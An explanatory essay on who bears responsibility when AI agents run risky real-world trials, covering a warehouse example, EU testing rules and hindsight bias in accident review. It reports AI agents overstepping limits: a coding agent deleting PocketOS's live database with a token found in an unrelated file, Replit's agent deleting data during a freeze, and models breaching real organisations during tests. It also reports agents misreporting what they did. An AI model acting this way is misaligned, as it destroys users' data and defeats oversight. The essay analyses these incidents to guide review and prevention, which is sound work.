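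## Who had to provide the alternative

An agent can use only the simulators, records and contacts it has. Suppose the warehouse owner installs an agent that can't use the simulator or contact the refrigeration engineer. When the agent needs to know whether a warmer setting is safe, its best plan is to try the setting in one room, which nets 50 on average and has a 10% chance of ruining food. The agent needs this trial, but the owner could have made it unnecessary by giving the agent access to both the simulator and the engineer. The best plan would then have netted 76.2, with a 0.4% chance of ruining food.

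### Three findings

A judge can therefore reach one of three findings about a source:

- The agent had a source that would have passed the necessity test, and ignored it.
- The agent had no such source, but the deployer, meaning the person or company that put the agent to work, could reasonably have supplied one.
- Nobody could reasonably have supplied one.

The possible findings are that the source was ignored, missing or unobtainable. A missing source may also be the fault of the developer who built the agent, or of a company whose systems it works on. One accident can involve several findings. For example, an agent may ignore the manual when its owner has also failed to give it the engineer's number, and neither failure excuses the other.

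The agent and the deployer choose at different times, so the same source can fail the test for one and pass it for the other. A simulator that takes six weeks to build can't help an agent that has to set tonight's temperature, but the owner may have started planning the installation in the spring, early enough to have one built.

The deployer can also spread the cost over many decisions. Suppose the simulator costs 2,000 to build. With no engineer to ask, it raises the net value of each decision from 50 to 63, so it pays for itself after 154 decisions. With an engineer, it raises the value only from 71 to 76.2, so it takes 385. An owner with one warehouse may never make that many decisions, and a judge shouldn't blame them for not building a simulator. A company that sells the same agent to a thousand warehouses passes both figures once each warehouse has made one decision.

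Sometimes the deployer supplies an inadequate source. If an agent first tests the deletion of "old-test" in a staging copy, as its instructions require, and the copy leaves out the payroll backups, the agent has used the source it was given. The fault lies with whoever built the copy, unless the agent could see that the copy was incomplete.

Developers have the most reason to claim that a source was unobtainable, but they have to show more than that they didn't have one. Another company may have run the same compressor for years and kept records, and the developer should at least have asked for them. If the claim is true, the trial was necessary for everybody, and whether anybody should have run it is a question of proportionality.

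### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms to manage reservations and payments. The agent was Anysphere's Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The cloud company Railway hosted the database.

Most of the story comes from PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. By his account, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it hit a credential error. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the error by deleting a storage volume that held the live data. It found an access token, which works like a password for programs, in a file unrelated to the task, and used it to send Railway a single command that deleted the volume in nine seconds.

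When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It listed the steps it had skipped, including checking whether other environments shared the volume and reading Railway's documentation. An investigator would have to check this list against the agent's log.

The necessity test fits this case well enough, even if one could argue that the agent was trying to fix an error rather than explore. It tried a remedy without knowing what else the remedy would affect, and people found out from the damage. There was also a definite question to settle beforehand, which was whether anything outside staging used the volume.

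Mahmoud Abdelwahab, an engineer at Railway, gives the company's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He confirms the command and the token but disagrees with Crane on two points that affect who was responsible.

| | Crane | Abdelwahab |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's task | A credential error in staging | Fixing "something unrelated" |
| The token | Created only to manage web domains, with no warning of its wider powers | Gave access to the whole account, which the set-up process didn't make obvious |
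| Narrower tokens | Railway didn't offer them | Railway offered them, down to a single environment |
| Safeguards on deletion | No confirmation | None through this interface, but a 48-hour delay in the dashboard |
| Backups | On the same volume, and lost with it | Railway also kept off-site copies, but the deletion made backups look unavailable |

Crane restored a three-month-old copy, and his customers spent that Saturday serving people whose reservations they couldn't see. Railway recovered the newer data by 27 April, apparently in full, according to *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic, so Crane is the only source for the account of the task, the credential error and the agent's instructions.

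### Agent, tool maker, host and customer

If Crane is right, the agent ignored several sources. It could have read in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume also deletes its backups. Its token worked for Railway's whole interface, so it could presumably have looked up what was using the volume. It could also have asked Crane. Each of these would have taken minutes, and he gives no reason why a routine staging task couldn't wait. The agent also shouldn't have used a token it found in an unrelated file, but that is a separate question of permission, and using the token would have been wrong even if the volume had been empty.

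Crane quotes Cursor's documentation as describing guardrails that can stop commands that might destroy a live system. A pause for approval would have given somebody at PocketOS a choice before the deletion. But outsiders probably can't judge Cursor's part without its own account, because they can't tell whether the guardrail failed, PocketOS had turned it off, or it never covered this kind of command.

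Crane considers Railway's failures arguably worse than Cursor's, because they were part of the platform's design and affected every customer with live data on it. He combines two kinds of failure that a judge should separate. The first was a missing source of evidence. If Railway's interface had warned that a live service was using the volume and required the volume's name before going ahead, the agent would have had the answer to the question it guessed at. The second was keeping backups on the same volume, which made a wrong guess more harmful but didn't deprive the agent of any evidence. That failure matters for containing harm and for proportionality.

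In Railway's defence, Abdelwahab explains that automated scripts rely on the interface to carry out any authenticated command at once. A compulsory confirmation could have broken those scripts, but an optional dry run or a delayed deletion wouldn't have. Railway chose delayed deletion, extending the dashboard's 48-hour delay to the interface within days. That suggests the change was easy to make, but not that its importance was obvious before the accident.

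PocketOS was both a victim and a deployer, as the AI Incident Database records. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* attributes the loss partly to a decision to give the agent access to the live system. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* reports that Crane replied to such criticism, "Didn't give it access, it found it". The agent did find the access itself, but PocketOS had run it where it could read the file.

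A narrower token might not have prevented the deletion, although Railway's account implies that it would have. The three kinds of token Abdelwahab lists limit where a token works, not which commands it allows. If Crane needed to manage domains on the live service, a token restricted to the live environment might still have been able to delete the live volume. A fourth option, meant for outside applications, allows more detailed permissions.

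PocketOS could more reliably have kept every live credential out of the agent's reach. The staging environment would then have been a real alternative source, because the agent could have deleted a staging volume to find out whether that fixed the error without harming anyone. PocketOS is at fault for not providing that source, but it has a partial excuse. Crane says he would never have stored the token if he had known what it could do, and Railway concedes that its set-up process was unclear.

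In a contrasting case from July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted a live database during a freeze in which he had told it to change nothing. His instruction had already ruled out the deletion, so the agent didn't need to ask whether to go ahead. Replit supplied the agent, the tools and the database, so it couldn't blame another supplier for the missing barrier between test and live data. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that Replit would separate the two kinds of data automatically.

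### The cheapest cost avoider

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed that when several parties could have prevented an accident, its cost should fall on the cheapest cost avoider, the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost. He wanted to minimise the total cost of accidents and of preventing them. A party that expects to pay for an accident has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the expected loss. In a 1972 article, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff instead asked which party was best placed to compare the cost of an accident with the cost of preventing it and act on the comparison. This test gives more weight to what each party knew.

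The warehouse tenants' contracts make them bear the loss from a bad trial, so by the owner's own calculation, trying at once is worth 90 and asking the engineer first is worth 77.8. Asking first would cost the owner 12.2 but cut the tenants' expected loss from 40 to 1.6. The tenants would therefore gain by paying the owner anything less than 38.4 to ask first, and the owner would gain by accepting anything above 12.2. If bargaining were free and everybody knew about the trial, they could make that deal, and the owner would phone the engineer first whoever bore the loss.

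In practice, the tenants may not hear about the trial until their fish has thawed. The owner knows about it beforehand and can ask the engineer at a cost of 3. On Calabresi's view, the owner should therefore bear the tenants' loss. The owner would then count all the harm when deciding, and asking first would be the best option.

For the PocketOS deletion, the answer depends on which part of the accident one considers. Railway could probably have prevented the permanent loss most easily, since it already had delayed deletion and could protect all its customers with one change. It also knew what its tokens could do, while Crane says he didn't. Crane's ranking of the companies agrees with this, but he had a stake in that ranking because he had angry customers to answer to and had already hired a lawyer.

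The agent could have checked what used the volume more easily than anyone else, in perhaps a minute. But an agent has no money to pay damages, and the prospect of paying gives it no reason to be careful. A company that can change how the agent behaves therefore has to pay. Anthropic can do so through training, Cursor through its tools and instructions, and the customer through what it lets the agent access.

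A judge can also go wrong by using Calabresi's rule to find a single culprit, because several precautions together catch more mistakes than one. Suppose the agent's own caution, Cursor's approval step and Railway's confirmation would each independently miss one mistaken deletion in ten. All three together would miss one in a thousand. So the two more expensive precautions may still be worth having, and naming the cheapest avoider doesn't excuse the companies that left them out.

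### Assigning responsibility in advance

Calabresi's question usually comes up once there is a loss to assign. One of van de Poel's conditions for responsible experiments with technology applies earlier. It requires a clear distribution of responsibilities for setting up, carrying out, monitoring, evaluating, adapting and stopping the experiment.

He developed this condition because the medical codes assume an identifiable experimenter with scientific training, and new technology often has none. Engineers, companies and governments share the work, and their existing roles don't necessarily reflect that they are running an experiment. At PocketOS, Crane was Railway's customer and Cursor's user, but he gives no sign that anyone was responsible for checking what the agent could reach from staging.

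Several parties can share a responsibility without weakening it. Van de Poel notes that the Nuremberg Code places the duty to check the quality of consent on each individual who initiates, directs or engages in an experiment. Taking the same approach to alternative sources would stop each company from assuming that another had checked. But if one company can do the job much better than the rest, it makes more sense to give that company the responsibility.

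A developer can believe that its test environment provides an alternative to a real-world trial when it has in fact started one. In July 2026, Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure that its models had breached real organisations during misconfigured security tests, and in August OpenAI published a report on a similar incident of its own.

The developer has a duty to build and seal the environment because the agent is badly placed to check it. An agent told to attack a simulated company has no reason to be surprised when it meets something that looks like a company. The more realistic the simulation normally is, the harder it is for the agent to notice a real company. The developer can inspect the connections before any agent starts, and a single inspection protects outsiders from every later run. Outsiders can't protect themselves in the same way because they don't know that a test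 is taking place.

### European rules on real-world testing

The European Union's AI Act assigns some of these responsibilities, mostly to the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system and puts it on the market under its own name. Article 60 governs real-world testing of high-risk systems before they go on sale. High-risk uses include some in employment, education and law enforcement. The final text of the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments (Council of the EU, 2026), extends Article 60 to high-risk AI in a range of regulated products.

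The provider must submit a testing plan to a national authority and get its approval, which can count as given if the authority doesn't reply within 30 days. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60a*, the plan describes the test's objectives, methods, location, participants, duration and monitoring. Under Article 61, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61 Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions*, participants must normally give informed consent beforehand. If the provider tests together with a deployer, they must make an agreement specifying their roles and responsibilities, much as van de Poel's condition requires. The provider is liable under ordinary law for any damage the test causes.

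Article 60 doesn't, however, require the provider to show that a simulator or existing records couldn't have answered the question. The Act defines real-world testing by contrast with a laboratory or simulated environment, but it lets providers test in the real world "at any time" before the system goes on the market. The rule closest to a necessity test is that a test may last no longer than its objectives require, and no longer than six months, with one possible extension of the same length. A provider can therefore comply with Article 60 and still run an unnecessary trial.

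The new Article 60a lets member states allow similar tests for another group of products, such as cars and aircraft, if they first adopt a framework with accountability arrangements and a high level of protection. It keeps many of Article 60's conditions, but not the requirement that people be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. Leaving that out may be realistic, since nobody can undo a car's failure to brake in time. But it also makes the question of alternatives most important for these tests.

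The rules on testing took effect well before most of the duties that the tests are meant to check.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The extended rules on real-world testing, and national authorities' powers to enforce the Act |
| 2 August 2027 | Each member state must have a regulatory sandbox in operation, alone or with others |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems |
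| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems built into regulated products |

Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing and AI regulatory sandbox* gives the date for the testing rules, and Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the dates for enforcement and the high-risk duties. According to Data Protection Report, enforcement can begin in practice only once a member state has set up its authority. A regulatory sandbox is a supervised programme, not software, in which a provider develops or tests a system under a plan agreed with the authority. The plan may include real-world tests.

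The amended Article 25 comes closer to requiring an alternative. It applies when one company turns another's AI system into a high-risk system, for example by changing its purpose. The original provider must then tell the new provider about the system's known limitations and the ways it fails, and give it technical access for testing and validation. That access may let the new provider learn in a laboratory what it would otherwise have learned from customers' use of the system. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Article 25 is also one of the high-risk provisions that were postponed.

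Probably none of this would have helped PocketOS. The Act doesn't list ordinary coding assistants as a high-risk use, and Cursor was already on the market.

### An agent that notices what is missing

So far the deployer and the developer have had most of the duty to supply alternatives. But one can argue that an agent that can notice it has no safe way to find something out should stop, or at least report the problem. The agent is often the only party present when the question comes up. No deployer can foresee every jumper or storage volume, and stopping usually does little harm compared with an irreversible mistake.

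This is a good argument for giving the agent a duty, but not for relieving anyone else of theirs. In the AGENTABSTAIN tests, models stopped in only 59% of the tasks where they should have. A company with similar tasks that relies on such an agent to notice every gap should expect it to miss about four in ten. A staging environment without live credentials protects live systems even when the agent misses a gap.

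Developers have begun to publish rules that ask agents for this kind of restraint. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude asks the model to take special care before destructive actions, since that is usually when checking with a person is most worthwhile. Because waiting for people greatly delays long tasks, it also encourages Claude to find other ways to ask its question, keep its choices reversible and carry on with other work. The constitution says that if Claude can't see how to do a task within the rules, it should report that rather than work around a safeguard. Claude should also be slow to conclude that a situation isn't real, which is directly relevant to leaky test environments.

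The late 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec puts more emphasis on limits agreed beforehand. The assistant should stay within the scope its users have approved, avoid side effects they wouldn't want, and favour steps that are easy to undo. This makes the deployer's role clearer, because somebody has to set the scope. It helps less if the scope was badly drawn, as when a user approves work "in staging" without knowing that staging shares a volume with the live system.

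Cursor's instructions, as the agent quoted them to Crane, were even narrower. They prohibited destructive or irreversible commands in git, a program for tracking changes to code, unless the user asked for them. Read literally, they didn't cover deleting a Railway volume, which isn't a git command. Anthropic's general rule does cover the deletion, but Anthropic had published it about three months earlier and its model still deleted the volume. Crane concludes that written instructions are only advisory, and that the systems an agent connects to must enforce the limits.

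Both companies' rules focus on whether to take a risky action. Neither company, at least in those versions, asks the agent to report separately that it had no way to find out what it needed to know. Such a report could be short. The warehouse agent might write that it needs to know how warm the pallets by the door would get at minus 17, that its simulator doesn't model the door, and that it has no contact for the engineer.

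The report would also change the owner's responsibility. Before receiving it, the owner might reasonably say that nobody had realised the agent lacked a source. An owner who replies "just try it" after receiving the report has chosen the trial over a phone call and is responsible for the missing source.

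## Judging necessity after an accident

Suppose the warehouse agent tries the warmer setting in one room and the fish spoils. Whether the trial was necessary still depends on what the owner and the agent could have known that evening, when the setting had a 10% chance of being unsafe. But anyone who reviews the case afterwards knows that the setting was unsafe, and this can distort their judgement in two ways.

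Hindsight bias makes an outcome seem more predictable than it was, so a reviewer might think the owner should have put the risk at 30% rather than 10%. Outcome bias makes a decision seem worse because it turned out badly, even to someone who knows the odds. A reviewer with this bias accepts the 10% estimate but still rates the trial lower than if the fish had survived.

### Hindsight bias

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of his 1975 paper, Fischhoff (2003) gave students in Israel short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Each account came with four possible outcomes. One group estimated the probability of each outcome from the account alone. The other groups also read that a particular outcome had happened, which was usually false. In all 24 comparisons, students who had read that an outcome happened gave it a higher average probability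 than the first group did, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. When Fischhoff asked other students to answer as if they didn't know the outcome, the average difference was still 9.2 points.

On average, learning the outcome roughly doubled the odds the students gave it. An error of that size can change the result of the necessity test. Suppose the only alternative to the one-room trial was a consultant who charged 30 and had a 0.6 chance of knowing whether the setting was safe. Before the trial, hiring the consultant would have reduced the expected loss by $0.6 \times 0.1 \times 400 = 24$, so it wasn't worth 30. If the reviewer doubles the odds, the 10% risk becomes about 18%, and the consultant seems to have been worth about 43. A reviewer who treats the loss as certain would value the consultant at 240.

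### Outcome bias

In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988), 20 students rated medical decisions on a scale from −3 to 3. In one case, a physician chose a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and lengthen his life, but killed 8% of patients. The average rating was 0.85 if the operation succeeded and −0.05 if the man died, though the students knew about the 8% risk of death in both cases. Most of those questioned afterwards said they shouldn't take outcomes into account.

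In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated this with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending. The ratings differed between endings by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, a large effect. Among people who said outcomes shouldn't count, the difference was still 0.64 standard deviations.

Another of Baron and Hershey's cases is closer to the necessity test because it concerns a decision not to gather evidence. A woman has a 5% chance of cancer, and she and her physician have agreed to treat it immediately only if the chance is at least 20%. An X-ray would detect 80% of cancers but give false alarms in 20% of healthy patients. Even a positive result would raise the chance only to about 17%, so the X-ray can't change the decision and isn't worth doing. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated skipping the X-ray at −1.0 if the woman turned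 out to be healthy and −9.3 if she had cancer. They rated doing it above 11 in either case.

In a later experiment, the outcome hardly affected how the students rated the physician who skipped the X-ray, but they still clearly preferred the physician who did the X-ray. People may therefore criticise a developer for failing to consult a source that couldn't have changed the decision.

Outcome bias can also make people judge cautious choices too harshly. In Baron and Hershey's study, students thought less of someone who took a certain $200 over an 80% chance of $300 when told that the gamble would have paid off. An owner who keeps the old setting on the engineer's advice may look timid if the new setting later proves safe at another warehouse.

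### The flood experiment

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested how hindsight affects judgements of negligence. They had 76 Stanford students listen to a half-hour recording, with slides, about a new drawbridge in Duluth. An operator on duty all winter could prevent a flood by raising the bridge if ice or debris collected under it. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would do $1,000,000 of damage, so hiring one was worthwhile if the annual chance of a preventable flood was above 10%.

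One group heard the evidence presented as a planning hearing and decided whether to hire the operator. The other groups heard nearly the same evidence presented as a trial, after the city had hired nobody and a flood had damaged a bakery. They had to decide whether the city was liable, using only what it could have known at the time. The judge also warned one of these groups about hindsight and asked its members to think of other ways events could have gone.

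| Group | Wanted the operator, or held the city liable |
|---|---|
| Before the flood | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| After the flood | 15 of 26 (57.7%) |
| After the flood, with a warning | 14 of 25 (56.0%) |

With so few students, the true difference between foresight and hindsight could be from about 11 to 55 percentage points. Some of it may come from the setting, since a trial encourages people to look for someone to blame. The warning made hardly any difference. Kamin and Rachlinski suggest that it may have failed because it only asked people to imagine other outcomes, whereas participants in the studies that reduced the bias had to state reasons or list facts that supported those outcomes.

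The students' probability estimates clustered on either side of 10%. The average was 15.9% among students who judged before the flood and wanted the operator, and 17.8% among those who judged after it and blamed the city. The students may have decided first and then chosen a number to match. A reviewer should therefore estimate the risk before calculating what level of risk would make the trial unnecessary.

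### How large the bias is

In *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (2004), Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a typical person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of people who don't. In *The hindsight bias* (1991), Christensen-Szalanski and Willham analyzed 122 studies, found a correlation of 0.17 and called the effect small. That correlation equals about 0.35 standard deviations, so the two analyses nearly agree. A modest shift can still change many verdicts if people's estimates are close to the threshold, as they were for the bridge.

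Guilbault and colleagues also found that hindsight bias was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it. However, FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, which tracks replications of Fischhoff's experiments, lists one success, with 890 participants, and two failures.

Kneer and Skoczen's *Outcome Effects, Moral Luck and the Hindsight Bias* reports ten experiments in legal settings with 2,043 people. When the outcome was harmful, people thought harm had been more likely, which led them to attribute more negligence and blame. Oeberst and Goeckenjan's *When Being Wise After the Event Results in Injustice* reports hindsight bias in professional judges' assessments of negligence. But in an experiment in *The Detrimental Effect of Hindsight, Culpable Causation, and Gender Biases*, hindsight changed people's probability estimates without changing their judgements of negligence. These experiments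 concern decisions by people and institutions, so the effect may be larger or smaller when reviewers judge an AI agent.

### How hindsight distorts the necessity test

It is easy to see after an accident which question the agent should have asked, even if it was one of many sensible questions beforehand. If the agent had time to ask five out of 30 equally sensible questions, it had a one in six chance of asking the right one. A critic who says that a single question would have prevented the accident needs to show what made that question stand out at the time.

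A repaired simulator can be just as misleading. Suppose investigators find that the fish spoiled because staff had propped the door open. The supplier adds an open door to the simulator, and the simulated fish thaws. It then looks as if a simulator test would have revealed the danger, but the version available that evening had no open door and would have shown the setting as safe. Harley, Connolly and Bernstein, in *Hindsight bias and law*, include visual evidence among the kinds of evidence that can lead to hindsight bias, so watching the replay may make this mistake more likely.

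An engineer with enough settings to adjust can make a simulator reproduce almost anything, so reproducing one accident doesn't show that the repaired simulator is accurate. A better check is to simulate nights when nothing went wrong. If the fish also thaws in 60 out of 200 of those, the simulator gives so many false alarms that reproducing the accident is weak evidence of its accuracy. The repair does show that somebody could have modelled the door. If the owner already knew that staff propped it open, the reviewer should ask why nobody asked for this change before the trial.

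Hindsight also makes particular facts seem more important. One of Fischhoff's accounts mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who read that the British had won rated this fact's relevance at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while those who read that the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.11. Similarly, one entry among thousands in an agent's log can look like an obvious warning once the reviewer knows what happened next.

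To judge such an entry, the reviewer has to count how often it appeared when nothing went wrong. Suppose that fish spoils on one ordinary night in 1,000, and that the log recorded a door alarm on 90% of those nights but also on 20% of harmless ones. The chance of spoilage on a night with an alarm is then

$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.9}{0.001 \times 0.9 + 0.999 \times 0.2} \approx 0.45\%.$$

The alarm implies an expected loss of about 1.8 on food worth 400. That may justify a glance at a camera, but not a call to the engineer, which costs 3.

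Similar trials that ended well are easy to overlook because nobody investigates them. In the warehouse example, asking the engineer first was better than trying at once if the risk was above 1.25%. If the owner had run 500 comparable trials without harm, the risk would be below 0.6% with 95% confidence by the rule of three, so it would have been reasonable not to ask. After 20 harmless trials, the upper bound on the risk is about 14%, which is too high to justify not asking. The count should exclude the accident itself, because the owner couldn't have known about it when deciding.

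### Confessions

An agent's own explanation may seem like conclusive evidence of what it was thinking. In its confession to Crane, quoted at length in Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*, the PocketOS agent wrote that it had violated every principle it was given. According to Information Age, Crane took this to show that Cursor's safeguards and PocketOS's own rules for the agent had failed at the same time.

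The confession is weak evidence of what the agent considered before the deletion. A language model generates an answer from the text in its context, which by then included the deletion and a question about why the agent had caused it. If the agent's earlier written reasoning was still in the context, the agent could reread it, but an investigator can read it too. Without that record, the agent could only produce a plausible explanation. The confession also lists checks that would have prevented this particular loss, out of the many that the agent had skipped.

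A reviewer should be able to tell from the log whether the agent opened Railway's documentation. But the reviewer needs something the agent wrote before sending the command to support the claim that it guessed the deletion would affect only staging.

An investigator can also test how much the outcome influences such explanations. They could give the same model 200 copies of the log up to the deletion, half ending with a note that the volume was empty and half with a note that it held live data. If the model admits to reckless guessing in 90 of the 100 copies where live data was lost and in only 5 of the others, its confession depends mostly on the outcome. Explanations can be wrong in the agent's favour too, as in the AGENTABSTAIN runs where agents acted and then claimed to have held back. An investigator can still use a confession as a list of things to check.

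### "Nobody could have known"

A reviewer worried about hindsight bias can overcorrect and excuse a developer who never looked. As Kamin and Rachlinski explain, the law judges defendants by what they *should* have known at the time. Suppose the compressor's manual warned against running it above minus 18 overnight, and the owner had never opened it. The owner didn't know, but could have found out in ten minutes. To test a claim that nobody could have known, the reviewer should work out what a reasonable search at the time would have found.

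People who don't know the outcome can also misjudge the risk. Kamin and Rachlinski suggest that people may underestimate dangers that haven't happened yet, so the 24% who wanted a bridge operator weren't necessarily better judges of the risk than the 57.7% who blamed the city in hindsight.

A bad outcome can also be fair evidence of carelessness when the reviewer knows less than the developer did. Suppose half of all developers skip the obvious checks, and their trials go wrong 10% of the time, compared with 2% for other developers. After an accident, with no other information, there is an 83% chance that the developer skipped the checks. That is a good reason to demand the developer's records. If they show that the developer did every check properly, the accident is no longer evidence of carelessness. A developer who kept no records can't rebut the suspicion this way.

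In the same example, nine out of ten careless trials cause no harm. A company that reviews only accidents will miss those, so it should also review a random sample of harmless trials.

### A procedure for review

The following steps limit how much the outcome can influence the verdict:

1. *Recover what existed at the time.* Before anyone repairs anything, save the log, the agent's instructions and permissions, the exact version of the model, the simulator and the documentation. Financial Express reports that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, replied to Crane that the deletion shouldn't have been possible and that the company had "evals", or tests, for this. An investigator would need those tests as they stood on the day of the deletion.

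2. *List the alternatives without knowing the outcome.* Give reviewers who haven't heard about the accident a file that ends just before the action. Mix it with files from harmless trials, because a request to review a single case suggests that something went wrong. Ask each reviewer to estimate the risk, name the sources they would consult and describe several ways the trial could end. A language model can do this job only if its training ended before the accident and it can't search the news. If everybody has heard about the accident, reviewers should at least write their lists before reading the details, and give reasons why the trial might have ended differently.

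3. *Run the old simulator unchanged.* Use the inputs available that evening, such as the weather forecast instead of the temperatures recorded later. Run it many times, because a rare failure may not show up in a few runs. If the fish thaws in 4% of runs, a developer who did ten runs would have had a 34% chance of seeing it at least once, and one who did 100 would have had a 98% chance. The reviewer therefore also has to decide how many runs the developer should have done.

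4. *Estimate what each of the other sources would have shown.* For logged data, remove everything recorded after the decision and choose the method of analysis before seeing its result. For a person, estimate the chance that they would have answered in time and known the answer. Record these estimates as probabilities, since "the engineer might have known" can mean 5% or 95%.

5. *Count comparable trials that caused no harm.* Include trials that produced the same warnings, and leave out any where nobody would have noticed the harm.

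6. *Decide, then read the outcome.* Apply the four questions of the necessity test and write down the finding first. Afterwards, change it only because of evidence that was available before the trial, such as a manual that the reviewers had overlooked.

Suppose the reviewers of the warehouse trial put the risk at 10% and the chance that the engineer would have known at 60%. Calling the engineer would have cost 3 and cut the expected loss by 24. The trial was therefore unnecessary, and would have been even if the fish had survived.

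This procedure takes time, so a company may reasonably save it for serious accidents and a small sample of other trials. Investigators can hide the outcome from reviewers more easily for an AI agent's decision than for most human decisions, because they can cut the log off before the action. But if the log doesn't include everything the agent could see, the reviewers will be judging a different decision from the one the agent faced.

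### Legal safeguards against hindsight

Courts have faced this problem for much longer. In American negligence law, the best-known statement of the *ex ante* standard is Judge Learned Hand's formula from 1947. Someone who failed to take a precaution is liable if

$$B < P \times L,$$

where $B$ is the burden of the precaution, $P$ the probability of the injury and $L$ the loss. Like the necessity test, this depends on the probability before the accident. *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* contrasts this rule, under which conduct matters and its outcome doesn't, with people's tendency to judge the same conduct more harshly when they know that it ended badly. The flood experiment shows the difficulty. The students had Hand's formula and an instruction to use only what the city could have known, but after the flood most of them still found the city liable. The standard defines what the judge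 should estimate but doesn't make the estimate accurate.

A defendant can try to explain hindsight bias to the jury. Temple Law's *I'm Not an Eye Doctor, But I'm Here to Help You* discusses a 2025 Idaho case in which a hospital wanted its expert to caution against the bias, because everyone at the trial knew that the patient had been having a stroke. Given the weak results for warnings, such testimony may not change many verdicts.

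Changing the jurors' task may work better. Kamin and Rachlinski suggest a special verdict form that would require jurors to list other ways events could have turned out. They also discuss a proposal to split trials so that jurors decide whether the defendant was careless before they learn the outcome. This is the only device that would remove the cause of the bias, but jurors can usually infer that there was an accident because nobody would have sued without one. Courts more often separate liability from damages, which can keep the severity of the harm from influencing the verdict on carelessness.

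If judges remain biased, the people they judge may change their behavior in response. Bigus and Georgiou (2025) model auditors who expect a court to judge them with hindsight bias. A mild bias makes them do more checking than is worthwhile. Under a strong enough bias, satisfying the court costs too much, so they choose the efficient level of effort and accept that they will sometimes pay damages. By the same reasoning, a developer who expects mildly biased reviews might run simulations that couldn't change any decision. One who expects to lose every case would have little reason to document what it checked.

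In United States federal courts, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence also prevents a plaintiff from using a safety measure taken after an accident to prove negligence. The court may admit the measure for other purposes, such as showing that it was feasible if the defendant denies this. The rule is partly meant to avoid discouraging repairs. In a federal negligence case over PocketOS, Railway's later decision to delay deletions wouldn't be admissible as proof of carelessness, but it might be if Railway claimed that it couldn't have done this earlier. An accident reviewer isn't bound by the rule, and needs to know about repairs in order to prevent the next accident. The reviewer can still treat a repaired simulator in the same way, as evidence of what somebody could have built but not of what the old version would have shown.
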